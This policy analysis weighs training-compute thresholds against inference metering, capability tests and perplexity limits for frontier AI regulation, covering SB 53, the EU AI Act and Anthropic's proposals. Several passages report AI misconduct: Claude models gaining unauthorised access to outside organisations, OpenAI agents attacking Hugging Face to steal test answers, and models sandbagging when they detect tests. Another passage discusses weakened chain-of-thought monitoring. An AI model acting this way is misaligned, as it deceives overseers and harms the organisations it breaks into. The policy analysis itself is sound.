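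The post gives no model names or individual totals. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out larger models. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP, that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less. If so, the threshold still covered the company's best model for at least part of the year. The models it missed would then be ones that led the field when they came out and that larger models later overtook.

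The post also doesn't explain how Anthropic counted training compute. The forum user backslashN reports a later clarification that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, so Anthropic didn't get below the threshold by leaving those stages out. It's less clear how the company treated synthetic data, the training of reward models or the compute used for a teacher model. These choices can change the total, as the comparison of European and Californian rules showed. A model at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP could cross the threshold under a broader count, while one at 2 × 10^25 almost certainly wouldn't.

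Anthropic had given a similar figure in early 2025, when it told a writer quoted by Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $20–40 million would pay for roughly 3 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. Some may have been, but most of the 2026 models didn't reach 10^26 FLOP.

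### The gap from 10^27 FLOP

Press reports put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, which roughly matches the long-run trend. At fourfold growth a year, Heim and Koessler's mid-2024 range for the frontier would have risen to between 2.8 × 10^26 and 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Most of 2026's Claude models are below that range.

The two figures can both be right, because the press figure may describe only the largest models. For a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP to match a rival's model trained with 10^27, Anthropic's methods would have to be more than ten times as efficient as the rival's. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, Anthropic would need a lead of more than two years in methods, which is hard to believe in a field where researchers often change employers and companies study each other's models. At Scher's median rate of 16-fold a year, the lead would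 be about ten months, which is more plausible.

The press figure could also be too high. If outsiders overestimated Anthropic's compute, they may have overestimated other companies' too. Ranking models by compute might then still match ranking them by capability reasonably well, and the only problem would be that California's threshold is too high. If they overestimated only Anthropic's, the ranking is unreliable, and even a lower threshold would treat similarly capable models differently unless it was low enough to include them all. McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors but can't compare the figures directly.

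More detailed disclosure could settle part of this. Kaplan published Anthropic's pre-training loss curve on the same day as McCandlish's post, but outsiders would also need to know how much compute was used for each model on the curve, as they would with OpenAI's loss data. An upper limit on compute for most of the models, without their names, isn't enough.

### Duties that depend on the model or the developer

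Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started training, a single model above 10^26 FLOP, and a large frontier developer if its revenue also exceeds $500 million. Releasing a model below the threshold doesn't change that status, but most of the resulting duties apply only to the company's frontier models.

| Duty | Who has it | Does it extend to the developer's models below the threshold? |
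|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | No, the framework has to cover only frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report with a new model | All frontier developers | No |
| Include summaries of catastrophic risk assessments in that report | Large frontier developers | No |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | No |
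| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No, though the law encourages it |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Apparently not, because the definition of catastrophic risk refers to frontier models |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports | Large frontier developers | Yes |

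A large developer might have a flagship model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a second model, trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, that is better at hacking. The developer must publish a safety framework, but the framework doesn't have to mention the second model. The developer can also release that model without a transparency report. If the model later causes a disaster, the law only encourages a report to the state.

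The whistleblower rules are broader because they cover any "foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, with no minimum compute. An employee responsible for critical safety risks could warn the attorney general about the second model, and the developer couldn't lawfully punish the employee for it if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the model created a serious and specific danger. These rules protect people who choose to come forward, but they don't give the state regular information. They also depend on the developer's flagship model, because a company whose only model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP isn't a frontier developer and the rules wouldn't apply to it.

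The main penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when one of them fails to publish required documents, report incidents or follow its framework. A developer that voluntarily publishes safety tests for a smaller model may be giving the public the same information, but it can stop without breaking these rules.

Anthropic therefore probably had no duty in California to publish transparency reports or report incidents for most of its 2026 models, even if Mythos or Fable made it a frontier developer. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover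 these incidents either. Whether compute was part of the reason depends on which Claude models were involved and how much compute was used to train them.

### Better training methods and token efficiency

The December disclosure points mainly to algorithmic progress. Some of the better algorithms may be methods of reasoning training.

Distillation could account for part of the low totals, since California's law doesn't mention the teacher's training compute. But a student usually remains somewhat weaker than its teacher, so distillation alone is a poor explanation for models that advanced the frontier. The explanation would be more plausible if the teacher was a stronger model that Anthropic hadn't released, or if the student was trained further with reinforcement learning.

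Token efficiency is unlikely to explain how Anthropic got below 10^26 FLOP. It could have lowered the totals by reducing the compute needed for reinforcement learning, but McCandlish's reported explanation doesn't mention this, and nobody outside the company knows how large the reduction would be. The available comparison also suggests otherwise, since Claude Fable 5.1 needed far more tokens than GPT-6 Astra for the same score. However, Fable may be one of the models above the threshold, so this is weak evidence about the smaller Claude models.

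Token efficiency also doesn't explain why the July attack went unreported. It can make running hundreds of agents cheaper, but neither the number of agents nor their cost affects whether SB 53 requires a report. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, as Anthropic has proposed since June, would bring more Claude models under the law. But under the state's reading of the incident definition, OpenAI would still have had no duty to report the attack.

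## Proposals to change the compute threshold

Legislators who want to keep compute as the trigger can lower the threshold, adjust it as the technology changes, or count inference compute as well as training compute. The first two options mainly address algorithmic progress. The third addresses models that make up for less training with more computation per answer, and token efficiency weakens it more than the other two.

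### Anthropic's proposal of 10^25 FLOP

When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 FLOP an "acceptable starting point". By June 2026 it wanted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes duties for developers that train models with more compute than that and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The duties go further than California's. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly have an independent evaluator examine their models, and governments would have some way to block or deter the most dangerous releases.

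The framework bases its scope on the training compute that potentially dangerous models currently need, so its threshold of 10^25 FLOP is meant to identify models that reach an absolute level of capability. How well it does so depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. For a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP when California's governor approved SB 53, a threshold of 10^25 is still low enough if requirements fall threefold a year, but already too high if they fall 16-fold a year. Anthropic acknowledges that requirements may fall and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later.

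The lower threshold is a clearer improvement for the relative job, since it would probably cover most of the 2026 Claude models that took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. It does little about distillation, because a student model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a frontier model's written solutions would still be far below the threshold.

### Small firms and the size filter

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, is the proposal's most prominent critic. After Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in Congress, Sacks wrote on 17 October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, he argued that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, and that rich laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily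 than small firms and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Judged on compute alone, Sacks has a point. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million in 2024, which many start-ups can raise. But the June framework requires a developer to be large as well, and that changes who has duties. Four invented companies show the difference from California's law:

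| Developer | Largest model | Duties under SB 53 | Duties under Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million in revenue, $200 million in research spending | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| No revenue, $1.5 billion in research spending | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | None | Full |
| $10 billion in revenue | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | None | Full |
| $100 million in revenue, $400 million in research spending | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Lighter set | None |

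The first company is the kind Sacks describes, and it would have no duties under the framework. The last company has some duties in California today but would have none under the framework. For small developers with very large models, Anthropic's proposal is therefore more lenient than California's current rules.

Sacks was attacking the October draft, so the strength of his objection depends partly on whether the draft has the same filter. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in the framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, calling the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. Both statements make it likely that the filter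 carried over, but neither mentions the size criteria. If the draft instead copied California's two tiers, every company with a model above 10^25 FLOP would have at least the lighter duties, and Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

Even with the filter, the threshold could eventually cover more companies, because Anthropic would adjust the $500 million for inflation but AI revenue is growing much faster than prices. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it is "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED answered that a handful arguably could, now that a competitive frontier model takes billions of dollars in capital. But a start-up that spends $1 billion a year on research can presumably pay for safety tests, so this complaint is weaker than the one about independent developers.

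Dario Amodei responded to the broader charge by saying that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies down while giving smaller competitors an advantage, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Anthropic has an obvious interest in being believed, but the June criteria fit his description.

Europe offers a partial check on Sacks's prediction. The European threshold is already 10^25 FLOP, with no exemption for small companies, and its duties have applied since August 2025. An American start-up that sells a model above that threshold in Europe is therefore already subject to rules that cover more developers than Anthropic's proposal would. Evidence that these duties have driven small developers out of the European market would support Sacks's prediction better than the gap between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP does.

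The filter could miss dangerous models, since a company of 50 people can build one. This would matter more if a federal law replaced the state laws. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Under the framework's size criteria, small developers with models above 10^26 FLOP would then no longer have the duties those state laws impose.

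### How many models each number would cover

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26 (both 90% intervals). Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would thus roughly double the number of models above it. They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year, so a fixed threshold would cover more and more models.

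These forecasts use outside estimates of training compute, and Anthropic says that outsiders have generally overestimated Claude's. If the same is true of other companies, the forecast count above 10^26 is too high, and lowering the threshold to 10^25 would make a larger difference than forecast.

The number of companies covered is a better measure of the burden than the number of models. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as meeting the June criteria. Microsoft may also meet them. It easily passes the spending test, so its status depends on whether reinforcement learning took MAI-Thinking-1, or any other model it has trained, past 10^25 FLOP. A few Chinese developers might qualify too. Even with these additions, the criteria would cover around ten companies rather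 than most of Silicon Valley.

*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes a federal draft that keeps the higher threshold of roughly 10^26 operations, along with a threshold of more than $500 million in annual revenue. The largest companies would probably be covered under either compute threshold, because each is likely to have trained at least one model above 10^26. If the duties apply to individual models, as they mostly do in California, the choice of compute threshold mainly determines how many of those companies' models the law covers.

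### Who can change the number

The European Commission has the strongest power to adjust a threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law without a new vote on the Act.

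The Commission has not used this power, so the threshold is still the 10^25 FLOP set in the original 2024 text, even though the Commission planned a review for 2026. One difficulty is that the Act's two considerations can conflict, since larger training runs are a reason to raise the threshold and better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

California's Department of Technology can recommend a change, but only the Legislature can make it. Under Anthropic's framework, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, with procedural and judicial safeguards against too much discretion. Hashim criticizes the leaked draft as rigid on related points because it never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

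The delay matters because the compute needed to train a model to a given capability keeps falling while officials deliberate. If it falls by a factor of g each year and the threshold stays fixed for T years, the threshold ends up too high by a factor of g^T.

| Procedure | Delay | Error at a threefold fall per year | Error at a 16-fold fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, full period for objections | 6 months | 1.7× | 4× |
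| Agency that resets the number once a year | 1 year | 3× | 16× |
| Yearly recommendation, then a year to pass a law | 2 years | 9× | 256× |

The European row does not include the time needed to draft the act, which could easily be longer than the period for objections. Any of these procedures would keep the error within a factor of ten at the slower rate, but only a delegated act would do so at the faster rate, and the Commission would have to adopt one more than once a year.

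### Indexed and relative thresholds

A statute could avoid the delay by including a formula for updating the threshold. For the absolute job, the threshold would fall at the same rate as the compute needed for a given capability. For the relative job, it would be a fixed share of the largest known training run, such as a tenth, so it would rise as the largest runs grew. The table starts both thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. It assumes that the largest run today took 10^27 FLOP, as press reports suggest, and that the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year.

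| Type of threshold | Today | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed to a threefold yearly fall | 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Indexed to a 16-fold yearly fall | 10^26 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

Indexing the threshold accounts directly for algorithmic progress, but it requires an agreed rate, and published estimates range from about twofold to 60-fold a year. After three years, the two indexed thresholds in the table differ by a factor of about 150. If a legislature chose the lower rate when the higher one was correct, its threshold would miss many dangerous models. If it chose the higher rate when the lower one was correct, it would regulate developers who used as little as 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $17,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. Developers also keep their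 best methods secret, so an index based on published models would lag behind progress at the companies that matter most.

Some versions of California's vetoed SB 1047 covered models above a set amount of compute and also models with similar capabilities, according to Transformer. Such a clause adjusts to better methods, distillation and longer reasoning without naming a rate. But somebody has to test a model to know whether the clause applies, so the developer can't work out its duties before training. Transformer calls the clause "a bit of a fudge" but defends it, arguing that the industry moves too fast for perfect rules.

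A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable for a regulator with a fixed staff. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year will be trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date, with little growth in that number between 2025 and 2028.

However, the formula would have done no better in 2026 than California's threshold. A tenth of 10^27 is 10^26, so it would have missed the same Claude models. Catching them would have required a share closer to a hundredth, which gives Anthropic's 10^25. One company could also raise the threshold for everyone by training a huge model with inefficient methods, which would release more efficient rivals from their duties. The formula also needs a reliable figure for the largest run, but most companies keep theirs secret. A regulator could reduce these problems by collecting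 the figures confidentially, publishing one number each January and continuing to cover any model that was above the threshold when it was trained.

A more cautious proposal is to raise the threshold only after tests show that models at the current level are safe. In 2024, Transformer suggested that governments test every model trained with more compute than GPT-4 and raise the threshold if nothing dangerous appeared at the level of GPT-5. Raising the threshold now would be hard to justify by that standard, because models have since completed cyber tasks that take skilled people most of a working day, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

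### Metering inference

A lower, indexed or relative threshold still misses a model that is trained with slightly less compute than the threshold and then given a very large inference budget. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the European threshold, the revoked American executive order and the British frontier AI code covers inference. The paper sorts twenty ways to govern models while they run into those that monitor use, those that verify a deployer's claims about its system, and those that enforce limits.

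Ansari rates each mechanism on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", using evidence from four vendors. For fifteen of the twenty mechanisms, the underlying commercial technology is already in production. The rating only means that the technology exists, not that a regulator could rely on it. A second rater checked seven of the mechanisms, agreed exactly on five, and placed the other two one step closer to "speculative".

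Ansari tests the mechanisms against different adversaries and finds that this readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium skill. No mechanism is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Someone who fine-tunes a model can remove its built-in controls, though controls on the surrounding platform may survive. The ratings come from commercial services, and the platform controls stop working when people run a downloaded model on their own machines.

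Part of Ansari's case for the shift goes further than the evidence. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training FLOP when a model answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 with enough sampling and longer reasoning. Hundredfold reductions have been measured mainly on tasks that are easy to check automatically, such as programming, and the comparison on science questions supports a reduction of about tenfold. But hacking is also easy to check, so a hundredfold reduction is plausible for some of the tasks that worry regulators.

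The most direct way to apply a compute rule to inference is to measure the FLOP spent on each query or task. The company running the model can calculate this from the model's size and the number of tokens it processes. Outsiders would need the number of active parameters to check the figure, and leading developers don't publish it. Users could also evade the rule by splitting one large task into many small ones or spreading it over many accounts. The second tactic is plausible, since Anthropic's allegations about distillation involved about 24,000 accounts.

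Metering a whole deployment would mean adding up all the compute that a customer, or a company running a model, uses over a day or a month. This would make it harder to avoid a threshold by splitting up tasks, and services already record tokens for billing. But a popular homework helper would use far more compute than a small group of skilled attackers, so the total is a poor measure of danger. Cloud providers could also check the identity of their largest customers, which Ansari notes other researchers have proposed for training. Inference is harder to supervise in this way because the requests are numerous, small and often written by software. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes much more on privacy than monitoring a training run.

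A rule for data centres could be based on the number of chips and the hours they run, which is the easiest measure to verify from outside. This measure would reveal a hidden cluster of chips, but not whether the chips were being used to answer questions, train a model or forecast the weather.

### How token efficiency loosens a limit on inference

Token efficiency barely affects a training threshold, because it leaves the counted total almost unchanged. A limit on inference compute counts exactly what token efficiency saves. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples learns to give the same answers in 5,000 tokens instead of 20,000, and a law sets the following limits:

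| What the rule meters | Limit | At 20,000 tokens per answer | At 5,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task | 3 × 10^15 FLOP | 4 × 10^15 FLOP, above the limit | 10^15 FLOP, below the limit |
| One deployment, per day | 2 × 10^21 FLOP | Reaches the limit at 500,000 answers | Reaches the limit at 2 million answers |
| One data centre, per day | 10^22 FLOP | Reaches the limit at 2.5 million answers | Reaches the limit at 10 million answers |

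The limit on each task no longer applies to the model, although its answers are as good as before. The other two still apply, but only after four times as many answers. To restrict the same activity as before, the legislature would have to divide all three limits by four.

The gap between current models is nearly as large as in this example. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored the same on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but Astra used an average of 27,000 tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. A limit of 50,000 tokens would have covered Fable but not Astra. The models might rank differently in FLOP, but a FLOP limit would still favor the one that used less computation for the same result.

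The developer can also get under a limit on each task with little extra compute, by making its existing model more concise. In the earlier example, fine-tuning the model on its own shortest correct solutions added about 0.4% to its training compute. Getting under a training threshold is harder, because the developer has to train a new model with less compute and find some way to keep the capability. The regulator couldn't treat brevity as a sign of evasion, because the developer would want shorter answers anyway, since they cost less to serve.

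Gains in token efficiency would also undermine a threshold that combines training and inference compute in one total. Under Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and given 100 times its ordinary inference compute performs like one trained with about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so a combined threshold of 10^26 would cover it. After a fourfold gain in token efficiency, the model would need only 25 times its original ordinary inference compute to perform equally well. Its combined figure would fall to about 8.6 × 10^25, below the threshold, with no loss of capability.

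A law could instead measure inference relative to the model's ordinary answers. If those answers also shrank to a quarter of their length, the ratio would stay at 100 and the model would remain covered. But whether a model is covered would then depend on what its developer counts as an ordinary answer, and models with an effort setting have no single ordinary answer length.

Shorter reasoning may also weaken another of Ansari's mechanisms, which is to monitor a model's written chain of thought for signs of what the model is doing. If a stronger model needs fewer written steps, a monitor has less to read. Rules about data centres hold up somewhat better, because chips are hard to hide and a regulator can count them however many tokens each answer takes. But these rules may also weaken, because the same chips can do more every year.

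### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of training thresholds can accept most of these criticisms and still want a filter of some kind. Transformer argues that if governments dropped thresholds and tested every new model for dangerous capabilities, developers would have to run thousands of evaluations, nearly all on models that plainly pose no such risk, which large companies could afford but start-ups could not. A model's number of users or demonstrated impact would be a worse filter, since both become known only after release. Compute is known earlier, and because it costs money, a high threshold selects developers that can pay for testing.

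Critics reply that a filter is useful only if it catches the dangerous models. Hooker expected compute to fail that test, and Ansari cites several later writers who agree at least in part. Watson calls compute-centric governance structurally inadequate and wants a weighted framework that includes other sources of capability. Alexander argues that highly capable open-weight models have made control through compute partly obsolete. Ansari would keep training compute as a preliminary screen and add rules for deployment.

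Some of the disagreement is about the cost of testing, which has changed since Transformer wrote in 2024. An attempt at one of AISI's cyber tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 1,000 attempts would cost around $10,000. A start-up that has spent millions on training can afford that. Biological risk tests that need expert staff or laboratory work would be harder to afford, as would the safety framework, audits and lawyers. A compute threshold is still worth having as a cheap filter, but automated testing reduces the cost of setting it low and testing some harmless models.

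Transformer's defence also relied on the assumptions that the most capable models were consistently those with the most training compute, and that a slowly rising threshold would spare small developers. In 2026, models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier, so raising the threshold from there would miss more such models. Anthropic's size filter could resolve this conflict because it protects small firms directly, which allows the compute threshold to be lowered without covering them. The compute threshold would then only need to exclude large companies that use AI but don't train powerful models.

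The defence also fits European law better than the American statutes, because the Commission can still designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. California's law has no second step to catch models the threshold misses, so a low threshold matters much more under laws like it.

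## Proposals to use capability or company size instead

A capability trigger applies duties according to what a model can do when tested. A model that reached a dangerous level of skill with a tenth of the usual training compute is treated the same as one that used the full amount, so neither distillation nor better training methods can exempt it. A developer-based trigger applies duties according to a company's revenue, spending or total compute, whatever methods the company uses. But a test result depends on how many tokens the model may use and whether it performs to its full ability, and a rule based on company size does not cover small companies.

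### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A law could set its trigger at a success rate on a fixed set of hacking tasks, in which the model tries to break into a program or simulated network and a computer records whether it succeeds. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for biological weapons, so testers ask the model expert questions about laboratory work or run an uplift trial. In an uplift trial, testers randomly split untrained volunteers into two groups, give one the model and the other only ordinary web search, and compare how far each gets with a harmless substitute task. The trigger could instead be a given difference between the two groups' results.

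The United States already tests some models' capabilities, but without a set threshold that triggers government action. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI laws, reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. An executive order in June 2026 kept this access voluntary. In the same month, the government used an export control directive to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Officials were evidently willing to act on what particular models could do, but developers had no published test score from which to predict when they would.

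A statute would have to state the token budget as well as the score. Suppose the trigger is a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks. A model solves 40% of them with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and gains 4 percentage points each time the budget doubles. Its developer then makes it four times as token-efficient, which has the same effect as doubling the budget twice and adds 8 percentage points.

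| Token budget per attempt | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 40% | 48% |
| 10 million | 48% | 56% |
| 50 million | 57% | 65% |

With the smallest token budget, the law never covers this model, and with the largest, it covers the model from the start. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the law covers the model only after its token efficiency improves, although its training compute has hardly changed. A capability test can therefore detect gains in token efficiency that a training compute threshold can't, but only if someone repeats the test after the developer has shortened the model's reasoning.

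A small budget can have a much larger effect than in this example, as AISI's time horizons for hacking tasks showed. Scores in AISI's network exercises did not stop improving as the budget rose, so a regulator may not be able to avoid the problem by raising the budget until they do. In that case, the budget in the law has to reflect how much a determined attacker could spend. Stating it in dollars would work better than in tokens, because the test would automatically allow more tokens as they became cheaper.

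### Models that hide what they can do

Tests can also fail because a model detects that it is being tested. Clues include a simulated company with no real customers or a task with an unusually tidy answer. Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. If a model then deliberately performs badly, its score falls below the trigger even though its ability hasn't changed. Shorter reasoning may make this harder to spot, since it leaves less room for the model to mention the test.

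Testers have some defences. They can fine-tune the model on a few correct solutions and test it again. If the score rises by more than that small amount of training could explain, the model was probably underperforming in the first test. They can also keep their tasks private, so that the developer doesn't see them and they don't end up in the model's training data. Testers also need a version of the model without its usual refusals, because refusals look the same as inability in the results, and users may later find ways around them.

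Tests can also overstate a model's capability. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, and a model that succeeds at this looks more skilled at the tested task than it is. For a safety law, overstating capability is a less serious error than understating it. Cheating in this way might also reveal a different dangerous skill.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, raises a more basic objection to testing for danger directly. It argues that much of regulation's value comes from finding out about risks before anyone can define them well. On this view, if rules apply only once a model has a clearly dangerous property, regulators start getting information too late. This objection is stronger for some risks than for others. Regulators now have workable tests for hacking, but nothing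 as clear for a model's tendency to deceive its developer.

### A composite score

A law could use an overall score instead of separate tests for each danger. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In its simplest form:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

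C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. If s is 1, a model should score 73% when its capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, and 27% when it is one unit below. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the published results at once.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, explains that any subset of benchmarks is enough to estimate a model's score. It also says that Anthropic used its own version, with internal and external benchmarks, when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. This flexibility helps a regulator with few staff, but the regulator would have to choose the benchmarks, because a developer could pick ones on which its model does poorly.

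A composite also lets the regulator add harder tests and keep the same scale when models approach the maximum score on older ones. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores can't rise much above 93%. A score of 90% on such a test could still mark a fixed level of ability, but it couldn't distinguish this year's best models from last year's.

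The index is less precise than a legal threshold requires. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. A threshold of 155 would fall inside that range, so lawmakers would have to specify whether the best estimate or one end of the range counts. Epoch AI's trend shows the best models gaining 16.6 points a year, so the 6.9-point range equals about five months of progress at the frontier.

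The formula also has no term for tokens, so a model tested at low effort and again at maximum effort gets two scores, and a statute would have to specify which one counts. A single number also hides narrow skills. A small model trained on a frontier model's programming solutions might be excellent at finding software flaws but poor at everything else, so its composite score could be modest. An absolute threshold therefore needs tests of the particular danger. A composite is better suited to a relative threshold. For example, a rule could cover every model within 15 points of the current leader, which at the present trend means roughly the last 11 months of frontier progress.

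### Europe's other criteria

European law already allows regulators to act on capability. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk without relying on the compute presumption, but it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. These include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the types of input and output, and the number of registered users. They also include benchmarks and other evaluations, such as how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. CSIS identifies this power over smaller models as a major difference from the American bills, which usually combine a high compute threshold with a test of cost or revenue.

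Some of the criteria measure reach. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of registered business users is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is, and it might be low for a model that people download and run without registering. It is also known only after release.

The annex sets no passing score or inference budget, so the Commission can take account of heavy inference, a distilled model's skills or a sudden gain in token efficiency, if it chooses to test for them. But a developer can't tell from the annex alone whether its next model will qualify. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, so a mistaken one need not be permanent.

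### The exchange over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that lies between training compute and tested capability. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text that it hasn't trained on. (It has no connection with the AI search service of the same name, as Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, reminds readers.) It is a different way of writing the average loss:

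Perplexity = e^(average loss)

A model that always gives equal probability to two tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 2. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reported the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7.

Pachocki favoured perplexity, arguing that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training one very good predictor. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a policy based on perplexity in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026),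 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post calls perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin also notes that the post doesn't specify the level of the first limit, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen if one didn't.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that laboratories should share such measurements, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. The first rests largely on OpenAI's own figures. The table combines those figures with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as Faisal (2026) reports them in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

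| Model | Pre-training loss | Perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 2.5 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 2.5 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 2.5 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 2.4 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models also improved with almost no change in loss, though by a smaller amount. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet score 130, 133 and 140.

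Ivanov infers from the trend in open-weight models that a limit on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most, if closed models behave the same way. Ivanov doesn't reject the idea for that reason, since half the current pace might be right. But progress after pre-training could also accelerate once a limit left no other way to improve models.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the figure look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. A milder change would be to train the model to give a probability of 10^−30 to a symbol that makes up one in every thousand tokens. Each appearance would add about 69 to the loss at that position, so the average would rise by 0.069, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.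 An auditor who looked at the loss token by token would quickly find this, but could more easily miss a change spread over the whole vocabulary.

Scores are hard to compare even when developers measure honestly. Mowshowitz points out that different tokenizers, training data and methods produce different scores. Researchers can correct for differences in tokenizers, as Ivanov did. A common set of test texts would help with the other differences, but a regulator would have to keep the texts secret and replace them often, because developers could otherwise train on them.

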